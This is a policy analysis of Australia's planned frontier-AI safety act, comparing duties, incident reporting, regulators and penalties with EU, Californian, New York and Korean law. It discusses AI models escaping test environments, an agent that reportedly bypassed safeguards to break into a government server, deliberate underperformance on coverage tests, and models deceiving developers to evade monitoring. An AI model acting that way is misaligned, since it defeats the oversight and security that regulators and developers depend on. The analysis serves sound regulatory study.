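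The plan therefore does not carry out the Senate committee's first recommendation, and it is more consistent with the April response than it seemed from the headlines. The government still relies on existing law for harmful uses of AI, but has added a new law for developers, whom existing law covers least well.

The ministers responsible for the rest of the law had set out their plans in July. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, listed five areas of work, all of which remain outside the frontier plan:

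- Online safety: a digital duty of care would make AI companies design for safety and deal with potential harms in advance.
- Privacy: the government is consulting on stronger data protection. The proposals include a right to have personal information erased and a higher standard of consent, according to So (2026), in *Federal government presents proposed updates to privacy laws accounting for AI*.
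- Consumer law: officials are examining surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about customers to set what they pay, and purchases that AI agents make on people's behalf.
- Workplaces: a forum of government, employers and unions has made AI safety one of its priorities.
- Federal agencies: a new framework would regulate automated decisions by government.

The duty of care could matter most. Fraser points out that a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm would be flexible enough to cover many kinds of AI service and could link the other measures. There is now a draft bill for this duty, as there is for privacy. The workplace and consumer items are further behind, as they commit the government only to holding discussions and examining options. Neely thinks it is dangerous for businesses to receive their obligations piece by piece, because each looks minor and none ever feels urgent.

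### A biased hiring tool

An employer might buy a program that ranks job applications and marks women down because it learned from the records of mostly male staff. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cites a similar case, in which Amazon abandoned an AI hiring program that favoured men.

Under existing law, an employer is responsible for discrimination whether a manager or a program ranked the applicants. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can complain, and she sees only her own rejection. The Privacy Act will help a little from 10 December 2026, when organisations it covers will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use (Australian Government, 2026). According to Neely, the privacy regulator's guidance treats this requirement as covering decisions that a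 human reviews, so an employer cannot avoid it by having someone glance at the results. The applicant could then learn that the employer uses such programs, but not why the program gave her a low score. The government is still considering a right to request such an explanation, but only as part of its work on government services, which would not help someone applying to a private company.

A broad AI act would impose duties earlier. The developer would have to check the program's data for bias, test the program before sale and tell the employer about its limitations. The employer would have to tell applicants about the program and give them a way to challenge the result. Both would have to keep records, which a regulator could examine without waiting for a complaint.

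Parliament could achieve much of this by amending existing laws, for instance by requiring employers to test hiring software for discrimination. The dissenting senators' approach could work here if the government actually made the amendments. The frontier plan would do almost nothing, because a simple ranking program is far less advanced than a frontier model.

### A model that escapes its test environment

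Suppose a frontier developer is testing an unreleased model on computers that are supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the model gets online and breaks into another organisation's server. The Medicare breach was similar. The Straits Times describes the system involved as a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training.

Most existing laws barely cover this case. Consumer law is of little use because the developer has not sold anything. Privacy law does not help much either if the model reaches no personal information. Offences for unauthorised access generally require a person who meant to gain it, and the developer's staff meant to prevent it. Duties to report data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure fall mainly on the organisation that was attacked, which may not know that anything happened. The digital duty of care might apply, but Fraser describes it as covering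 harm from companies' services, and a model in a laboratory is not yet a service.

The broad act of 2024 would not have done much better. Several of its main duties, including assessing compliance, were checks due before a system went on the market, and this model escaped before then. But developers would have had to maintain cybersecurity and manage risks from the start, which might have made the escape less likely. Under the disclosure rule, the government would have learned that the training run existed, but not that it had gone wrong. The information-sharing guardrail would have had businesses using AI report serious failures to the developer, who in this case already knows.

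The duties announced in November fit the case much better. Xinhua reports that companies would have to maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment and notify the government of incidents. A regulator could therefore ask the developer how it had isolated the model, and penalise it for staying silent, without having to prove criminal intent.

Without a new act, parliament could add a reporting duty for frontier developers to an existing cybersecurity law and put the proposed "failure to prevent" offence in the criminal code. The best reason for a dedicated act is that these amendments would not create a body able to judge, before something went wrong, whether a developer's precautions were adequate. An existing regulator could take on that job, but it would need new powers, new staff and access to models, and amendments that provided all of these would amount to an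 AI safety act.

Many businesses now build their tools on frontier models, which creates a harder case between the two examples. A hiring program could inherit bias from a model that neither the employer nor the software vendor can inspect. Discrimination law would apply to the employer. The frontier regulator would supervise the developer for safety and security, but might never test the model for bias in hiring. The broad act would have required the developer to give businesses building on the model information about its data, design and limitations. Nothing the government announced in November clearly replaces that duty, so unless the digital duty of care or the privacy reforms cover it, the employer will be answerable for a flaw it has no way to find.

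## Whom should the act cover, and what should it require of them?

An act for frontier developers has to define them clearly enough for a company to know whether it is covered. Parliament could define them by the computing power they use, what their models can do or how much they earn, or it could let a minister name the companies. Each method has a weakness that a company could exploit or that will become apparent over time, and laws elsewhere combine these methods.

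Four of those laws are useful comparisons. The European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments have brought most of it into line with California's law.

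### Counting the arithmetic

All four laws use training compute, because a company can estimate it before training starts. The standard estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every token the model reads. Training also runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

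Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is well above the 10^25 operations beyond which the EU act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but only about a third of the 10^26 that would bring it under the Californian law. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the Californian threshold with a model of this size. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is close to this example, with 405 billion parameters.

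New York and South Korea also set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. The South Korean decree adds that the system must use the most advanced technology and be able to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company whose system exceeds the threshold could therefore still argue that the system doesn't meet one of the other conditions.

A company can stay below a compute threshold through good engineering alone. The V3 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. V3 still competed with the leading models when it came out in December 2024.

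Other methods are easier to use deliberately. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some distilled models for this reason. A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding to its training compute.

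The counting rules therefore need as much care as the number. The formula covers only the first stage of training, and developers now use a lot of compute in later stages. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The EU act counts cumulative compute, and the Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate artificial training data.

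A fixed threshold will also become too broad. As chips improve, more companies will cross 10^26 operations without being near the frontier, and the act will end up regulating ordinary businesses. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act. In California, a state agency must recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Australia would do better to put the number in regulations, where a minister can change it and parliament can disallow the change.

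### Capability, revenue and designation

A capability test comes closest to measuring what the law is trying to control. If the worry is that a model can break into computer networks, the obvious approach is to test whether it can. The EU act does this in principle. Its underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and compute above a threshold only creates a presumption that it does, which the developer can contest with evidence.

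Somebody must test a model before anyone knows whether the act applies to it. This will usually be the developer, which has little reason to test thoroughly. It could use an easy test, stop before finding the model's best performance, or train the model to do badly on the tasks that determine coverage. Tests also soon become too easy, so a regulator that fixed one in law would have to update it constantly.

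California and New York use revenue to decide which developers bear the heavier duties. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than US$500 million in the previous year. This spares universities and small companies, but revenue measures the ability to pay for compliance and is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised money in 2025 at a valuation of about US$32 billion without having sold anything. Such a company could train a very capable model and avoid the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed US$500 million.

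Designation lets a government cover cases that fall outside the numerical thresholds. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if it is equivalent in capability or impact. The criteria, set out in an annex to the act, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a candidate. But a minister can only designate a model that he or she knows about, and may not know about unreleased ones. Companies will lobby against designation and may challenge it in court, and a government that wants their investment may be slow to use the power.

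The most workable combination seems to be a compute threshold that companies must report crossing and a power to designate efficient models that fall below it. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of meeting its threshold or learning that they will, so the notice can arrive before training is finished. Low revenue is a better reason to reduce a company's paperwork than to exempt it, since a small company should still have to report it if its model escapes.

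### What counts as operating in Australia?

Australia also has to decide which foreign companies the act should cover. PM&C's September consultation, *Getting it right* (2026), was about building AI infrastructure in Australia. Neely reports that, besides the safety conditions for frontier training, the proposals covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more.

A threshold in megawatts is based on a data centre's power capacity, so it would cover a large data centre in Sydney that trained no frontier models and miss a frontier model trained in Texas and sold to Australian hospitals. The November plan has a wider reach because it would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express.

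"Operate" still needs a definition. It could mean having an office in Australia, selling to Australian customers, or supplying a model that another company builds into a product sold here. OpenAI has Australian customers, so most definitions would have covered it at the time of the Medicare breach, even though the agent involved was never on sale. None of these definitions would cover a developer with no Australian business whose agent broke into an Australian server. At least for incident reports, the act could apply to any frontier developer whose system affects a computer in Australia, although this would be hard to enforce abroad.

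### The six obligations

The government has announced six obligations for the companies it decides to cover. As So lists them, companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- inform the government of cybersecurity incidents;
- permit independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
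- respond to changes in standards and rules as the technology develops.

These are headings for a law that officials have not yet written. According to EconoTimes, the government has published no estimate of compliance costs and promises more consultation before it gives details. The list does not include whistleblowers or liability to injured people.

Accounts of the third obligation also differ. White describes reports of incidents involving the companies' systems, while So refers to cybersecurity incidents. White's wider version would cover a model that deceived its developer during testing, but So's might not.

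### Frameworks and risk assessments

A safety framework is a company's written account of which dangers it looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Under SB 53, a large developer must write one, publish it and follow it. The developer must also review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The duty to follow the framework matters most, because it makes breaking a published promise illegal. The weakness is that the company writes the promises itself and can make them vague enough to keep easily.

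The EU's act, by contrast, requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Signatories must have a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. They send the full version to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

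A framework covers the whole company, while a risk assessment covers one model. California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessment before or when it releases a new frontier model. Under the European code, the developer normally sends the AI Office a much fuller report by the time the model goes on the market. South Korea requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to submit the results to the science ministry. The Australian announcement gives no timing. If the assessment is due on release day, a regulator will be reading it while customers are already using the model, so the act should probably set a date some weeks earlier.

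None of these laws sets a limit on acceptable risk. SB 53 comes closest. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over US$1 billion in damage, through certain routes such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. But the developer decides when a model is too risky to release. The European code also leaves companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's view of them.

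Parliament would find it hard to do better immediately. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. An act could still name the outcomes it is meant to prevent and require the regulator to publish thresholds, so that a public body would set them instead of the companies.

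### Security and internal use

Frontier developers must protect a model's weights from theft, since anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. They must also keep the model from getting out of its test environment. The EU act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment it runs on, and SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights. Both rules are mainly about theft. The Australian wording covers every stage of development, so it could include containment as well, and leaving containment out would be odd after the Medicare breach.

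Rules that begin at release do not cover a growing share of what companies do with their models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the British prime minister reading from a letter the AI Security Institute sent him. According to the letter, AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence this is speeding up development. The institute considered it highly uncertain how far this would go. A model doing such work has access to the company's own code and computers, often months before any customer sees the model.

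California has the most specific rule on developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must cover this use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York follows the same approach. The text of the EU act is weaker because its duties depend on placing a model on the market, although the code calls for signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life.

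These duties only require reporting, but a stronger Australian duty could require a company to assess a model before giving it access to internal systems, log what it does there, and keep it off the open internet until it has passed certain tests. Developers would object that researchers start and change experiments every day and cannot file a form for each one. That is a fair objection to requiring a permit for every experiment, but a weaker one to requiring a single assessment when a new model is first used inside the company.

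### Independent evaluation

The Australian plan would go further on outside evaluation than either American law, if the final act matches the announcement. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The European code requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

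A company could meet a duty to "permit" an evaluation by choosing a friendly firm, paying it and giving it three days with the finished product. For the duty to have much effect, the act would have to specify who picks the evaluator, how early the work begins, and whether the evaluator can publish its results without the company's approval. The state's own powers to get access to a model are a separate matter.

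### Incident reporting

The laws differ most clearly in their deadlines. The deadline in the EU act itself is only "without undue delay", so the European figures below come from the code of practice.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
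| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| South Korea | Safety incident | No deadline; companies must have a system for monitoring and responding |
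| Australian plan | Incident | "Rapid", with no figure yet |

Australia already has a shorter deadline for reporting cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Operators must report an attack within 12 hours if it significantly affects an essential service, and within 72 hours if it is less severe. Burke, the home affairs minister, wants something similar for AI. White quotes him as saying mandatory reporting would ensure that it "occurs immediately".

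The deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach, so it would have missed every deadline in the table if the breach counted as an incident.

The breach probably would not have counted under the Californian law. SB 53 covers loss of control over a model or theft of its weights only if death or injury results. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a government server and harms nobody fits none of these well. The European code is a better match, since a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach triggers the five-day deadline, but OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious or that the agent was not a model on the European market.

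The definition of an incident is therefore more important for Australia than the choice between 24 and 72 hours. A definition based on harm would have missed the event that led to the law. One based on behaviour would cover any case in which a model gained access its developer had not authorised, left its test environment or disabled monitoring, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also produce many more reports to read, most of them trivial. To keep the numbers down, the act could require a short notice within a day or so for behaviour outside the company's own systems, followed by a fuller account, and let the company put lesser internal events in a regular summary.

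### Whistleblowers and liability

Outsiders often learn about safety problems from employees. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told a British committee why they had left over safety concerns. Members put this evidence directly to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

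SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger to the public. This protection doesn't cover employees in other jobs, such as an engineer who happens to notice a danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The EU act relies on the Union's general whistleblower law, which also covers contractors and former staff. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's ordinary labour law.

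Australia's Corporations Act already protects company employees who report conduct that endangers the public, but only if they report it to an approved recipient, such as the corporate regulator. Parliament could fairly easily add the AI safety regulator to the list of recipients. This would help staff in Sydney more than those in San Francisco, where most of the useful witnesses work and Californian law matters more.

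The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses often have less money and are less able to spot the risk. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. An act could do this by voiding contract terms that shift liability to deployers, or by letting an injured person sue the developer and the deployer together.

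The EU will soon do part of this through a separate law. Its revised product liability rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, and let people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless, though they must still show that the product was defective. The American acts give injured people no new right to sue. Developers argue that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. That defence is reasonable when a customer has deliberately removed the safeguards, but less convincing when the model caused the harm while doing what the customer asked.

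### The ten gaps

In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The table uses these gaps as a checklist to show how much each of the other laws covers, and it counts the European code as part of the EU's rules.

| Gap in the British framework | EU | California | New York | South Korea | Australian plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
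| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Not announced |
| Legal powers over access to models | Yes | No | No | Partly | Promised |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Partly | No | No | No | Promised |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Promised |
| Safety evidence before release | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
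| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Promised |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Yes | No | No | Partly | Not announced |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Partly | No | No | No | Not announced |
| Liability and redress | Partly | No | No | No | Not announced |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not announced |

The EU has an entry in every row, but several depend on companies following a voluntary code, which Meta refused to sign. California and New York require companies to disclose publicly what they do, and punish them mainly for failing to disclose or for lying. This approach costs little to run and is hard to object to, and it gives the public information that companies in the EU can give to the AI Office alone.

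On paper, the Australian plan is strongest where the American laws are weakest, in independent checks and access. It does not yet address the last four gaps. The government is also planning a digital duty of care and considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which may cover some of these gaps, but nobody has said that either will.

The British committee doubts that filling the gaps individually would be enough, and argues that five approaches may be needed together: targeted laws for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international agreements. The general duty is the most relevant to an Australian act. If the law lists specific duties, a company knows exactly what it must do, but it can meet them all and still release something dangerous in a way the list did not foresee. A general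 duty covers dangers nobody foresaw, but companies can't be sure what it requires until a court or regulator explains it. Australian workplace safety law combines a broad duty to keep people safe with detailed regulations for particular hazards, so Australian businesses would be familiar with using both.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case because most of these duties depend on the developer keeping control of its model. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see who is using the model or for what, so it learns of few incidents to report. It can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch. Users can also remove the safeguards with a small amount of further training. The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the new developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training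 compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than anyone would need to remove its safeguards.

The British committee lists safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. It expects the low cost of open-weight models to speed their adoption worldwide, so systems built outside Britain could become embedded in the British economy.

Open-weight models are still worth having. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to a foreign company. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which they cannot do with a model offered only through a website, and small companies can build products without paying a competitor for access. For a country that wants sovereign AI but has no frontier developer, open-weight models are also the only advanced AI that a foreign company or government cannot switch off.

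Opponents of special rules add that restricting one developer achieves little if a similar model is already available. An Australian company that had to withhold its weights would lose customers, while anyone with bad intentions would download a Chinese model instead. This argument is persuasive for models that lag behind the best already published, but not for the first open release of a dangerous capability, because no equivalent is available yet.

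Existing laws mostly do not address the difficulty of withdrawing a model once its weights are public. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. SB 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor adds requirements for them, so a developer publishes the same report whether or not it can later withdraw the model. Compute thresholds widen the gap because some open-weight models fall below them. Llama 3.1 was below California's threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 was below both California's and the EU's.

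An Australian act could treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision with stricter conditions. The developer would test the model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards, since some will. The act could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, while it can still withdraw the model. Developers could freely publish the weights of models below a certain level of capability.

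These conditions would work for a developer that does business in Australia. If a developer does not, the act could put duties on the cloud companies that host its model for Australian customers, such as checking that someone independent has tested it. Those duties would not affect a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

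## Who should enforce the act, and who may stop a model?

An AI safety act needs a public body that can investigate and punish companies, but a fine does little to stop a model that is about to do serious damage. Australia has promised a new regulator with the power to penalise, but has not announced how independent the regulator will be or whether anyone will be able to order a company to withdraw a model. The best arrangement is probably a regulator that is separate from the AI Safety Institute but can use its testers, along with a legal power to stop a model that requires evidence, applies for a limited time and allows the company to appeal.

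### Four homes for enforcement

A new regulator could focus on one job and hire people for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants Britain to create one that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Australia has chosen this option, and White reports that the new body will oversee the implementation and enforcement of the duties. The drawback is that a new agency needs an act, a head and trained staff before it can investigate anyone, while developers release new models every few months.

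An existing regulator could start sooner than a new one. New York's RAISE Act puts its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and has its own investigators and lawyers. Australia's nearest candidates are the eSafety Commissioner, which deals with harmful online content, and the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, the part of the Department of Home Affairs that enforces security rules for critical infrastructure such as power grids and ports. Neither has supervised the training of a model. An existing agency could also give frontier AI less attention than its older and larger responsibilities.

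Britain has gone further and left AI to all its existing regulators. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, defended this approach in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth. The Labour government took a similar position in April, when technology minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that all but a small minority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

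The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises this approach as adaptable, but warns that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to carry it out. A House of Commons committee had similar doubts in 2024, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reads the committee's final report as a judgement that the approach was unravelling. A simpler objection for an act about frontier developers is that a model still in training has no point of use and therefore no regulator.

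A coordinating office would leave enforcement to existing regulators and look for gaps. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has proposed a statutory AI Authority that would coordinate regulators and monitor risks across the economy. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites a survey in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator. That is weak evidence for his proposal, since people who want a regulator may expect it to do more than coordinate.

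Australia already has a coordinating body, the Office of AI. Its job includes designing the AI standards, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), and it will also draft them, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The office would be a poor enforcer because it is part of the prime minister's department, and the prime minister is trying to attract the companies the act would regulate. It could still be useful beside a regulator, for instance in deciding who handles a biased hiring tool built on a frontier model.

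California uses none of these. Its attorney general sues developers, and its emergency office collects their reports. This is cheap, but nobody in the state supervises the companies full-time.

### Should the testers also enforce the law?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to keep Britain's regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. It says the institute's work so far has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and it wants to protect both. The argument is that companies will show an adviser things they would hide from an enforcer. An engineer might explain a weak safeguard to the institute's testers, but would consult a lawyer first if those testers could fine the company. Enforcement work could also put off researchers who would rather run experiments than prepare legal cases.

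Australia separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Safety Authority issues licences and punishes breaches. Airlines and pilots can therefore be more open with the investigators.

Others want to combine them. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* calls for legislation to give the British institute a statutory basis and regulatory powers. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would build a regulator around the institute. Under its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the regulator could order the shutdown of a model, and a scientific advisory group would work closely with the regulator's board.

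The best argument for having one body both test models and enforce the act is that very few people can test a frontier model well. Two public bodies would compete for the same recruits, and the regulator would have to act on results that somebody else produced. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks Britain already has this problem, describing the AI Security Institute's technical work as world-class but disconnected from regulatory action, so that finding a risk does not lead to preventing it. The European Union has avoided the problem by having one body, the Commission's AI Office, evaluate models and supervise their developers.

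The institute would lose information by gaining powers if companies cooperate because it cannot punish them, but it would lose very little if they cooperate because expert testing is useful and a refusal would look bad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, give evidence for both views. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and has recruited top technical staff for less than the private sector pays. But they report that its access to unreleased models, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat. Voluntary cooperation may therefore decline whether or not the institute gains powers.

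Australia's institute is much younger and has less voluntary cooperation to lose, but Australia has fewer specialists to divide between two bodies. A reasonable compromise is for the institute to test models and publish research, and for the regulator to decide whether to punish or stop a company. The act would let the regulator commission tests from the institute, so that both bodies could draw on the same specialists. It would also list the dangers that the institute must report to the regulator, so that companies would know in advance which conversations with the institute could lead to enforcement.

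### What makes a regulator independent?

The government wants frontier developers to be safe and to invest. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the difficulty of punishing companies for poor safety without discouraging investment. A minister about to open a large data centre with an AI company would have an obvious reason to ask the regulator to be lenient with that company, but an act can make such a request harder to grant.

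The act could give the head of the enforcement body a fixed term of about five years, longer than a parliament, so that the head does not depend on one government for reappointment. It should also limit the grounds for removal to misconduct, incapacity and similar failings, because a long term offers little protection if a minister can dismiss the head over a disagreement.

Ministerial directions need a limit too. Australia's competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), is a useful precedent. The minister can give it written directions and must publish them, but cannot direct how it enforces the main competition rules. An AI act could similarly let a minister set general priorities, such as more attention to cyber risks, but forbid directions about a particular company or model.

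A government that cannot direct a regulator can still weaken it by cutting its funding. Australia funds its banking regulator mostly through a compulsory levy on the financial industry, and could charge frontier developers in the same way. Because the levy would fall on so few companies, the act should set it by formula, so that no company can bargain over its share or threaten to withhold it.

Staffing the regulator may be the hardest part. On ordinary public service pay, it will lose people to the companies it supervises, and some of its best recruits will have come from those companies. Higher pay scales for technical specialists would help. So would a rule that former staff wait some months before joining a company they have investigated, although a long wait would put off applicants. The British institute's success suggests interesting work can make up for part of the pay gap, at least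 for people early in their careers.

A regulator that is independent of ministers should still answer to parliament. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July, and the institute had taken almost two months to confirm the request. An act could prevent such delays by requiring the regulator's head to appear before a parliamentary committee at set intervals.

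### How large are the fines?

The maximum financial penalties under laws in force elsewhere differ enormously. The table applies each one to OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about US$13 billion, as an example.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI took to earn it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
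| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | US$1 million per violation | 40 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations | 40 minutes, then 2 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Science ministry | 30 million won, about US$20,000 | Under a minute |

The European figure is 3% of US$13 billion, or US$390 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has revenue of around US$400 billion, it would be about US$12 billion. These are upper limits, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted.

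The American fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves, but they may have some effect because fines for several violations can add up and a court case would damage a company's reputation with customers and investors. South Korea's fine is even smaller. It applies mainly to companies that fail to tell users about AI, appoint a local representative or obey a correction order, and the government has promised not to impose it for at least the first year.

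Australia's prime minister has promised "significant penalties" (Business Standard, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026), but the amounts are still unspecified (Mills, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026). Existing law gives some idea of what parliament would accept. The maximum penalty for a company that commits a serious breach of privacy is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, or 30% of its adjusted turnover during the breach.

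That can be weaker than the European rule, even though it sounds tougher, because adjusted turnover mostly leaves out sales with no connection to Australia. For a developer with A$100 million in Australian sales over the period, 30% is A$30 million, so the A$50 million figure would apply instead. The European maximum for OpenAI is roughly ten times as much. An Australian act that copied the privacy formula would therefore be weakest against a foreign company with a dangerous model and few Australian customers. Using worldwide revenue would fix this, though the regulator might struggle to collect the penalty from a company with no assets in Australia.

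Criminal penalties, which the government has agreed to consider, have a similar problem because most of the executives live in the United States. Extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and an Australian "failure to prevent" offence may have no American equivalent.

### Who could stop a model, and on what evidence?

A company racing its competitors may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it cannot treat an order to withdraw its product that way. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a power to order withdrawal among the ten gaps it identifies in the British framework. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and intervene", according to Byrne. Burnham did not specify who would intervene or under what law.

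The EU has the clearest power to stop a model. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Somewhat oddly, the Commission can demand withdrawal if it finds the step necessary and appropriate, but to demand less drastic measures that reduce a risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The EU's AI Act sets no time limit, but the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

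South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of the country's AI act. This power does not cover a developer that has followed every rule and still built something dangerous. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader rule, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule.

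Australian law has emergency powers that could serve as precedents. During a serious cyber incident affecting critical infrastructure, the home affairs minister can authorise directions to a company that is unwilling or unable to deal with it, if no other law offers an effective response. The authorisation lasts at most 20 days, although the minister can issue a new one. Under consumer law, a minister can ban a product that may injure people for 60 days and extend the ban to 120. Neither power suits a frontier model well, since the model may not be critical infrastructure or a consumer product, but in both cases parliament has allowed quick action for a limited time.

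Suppose the institute finds that a newly released model can break into hospital networks without help, and the developer disputes the result. A minister could act within hours but might be responding to headlines or to pressure from the developer. A court would be more impartial, but a judge would need days to understand the evidence. The regulator is best placed to act first, because it can interpret the test results and, unlike a minister, has no political interest in announcing new investment.

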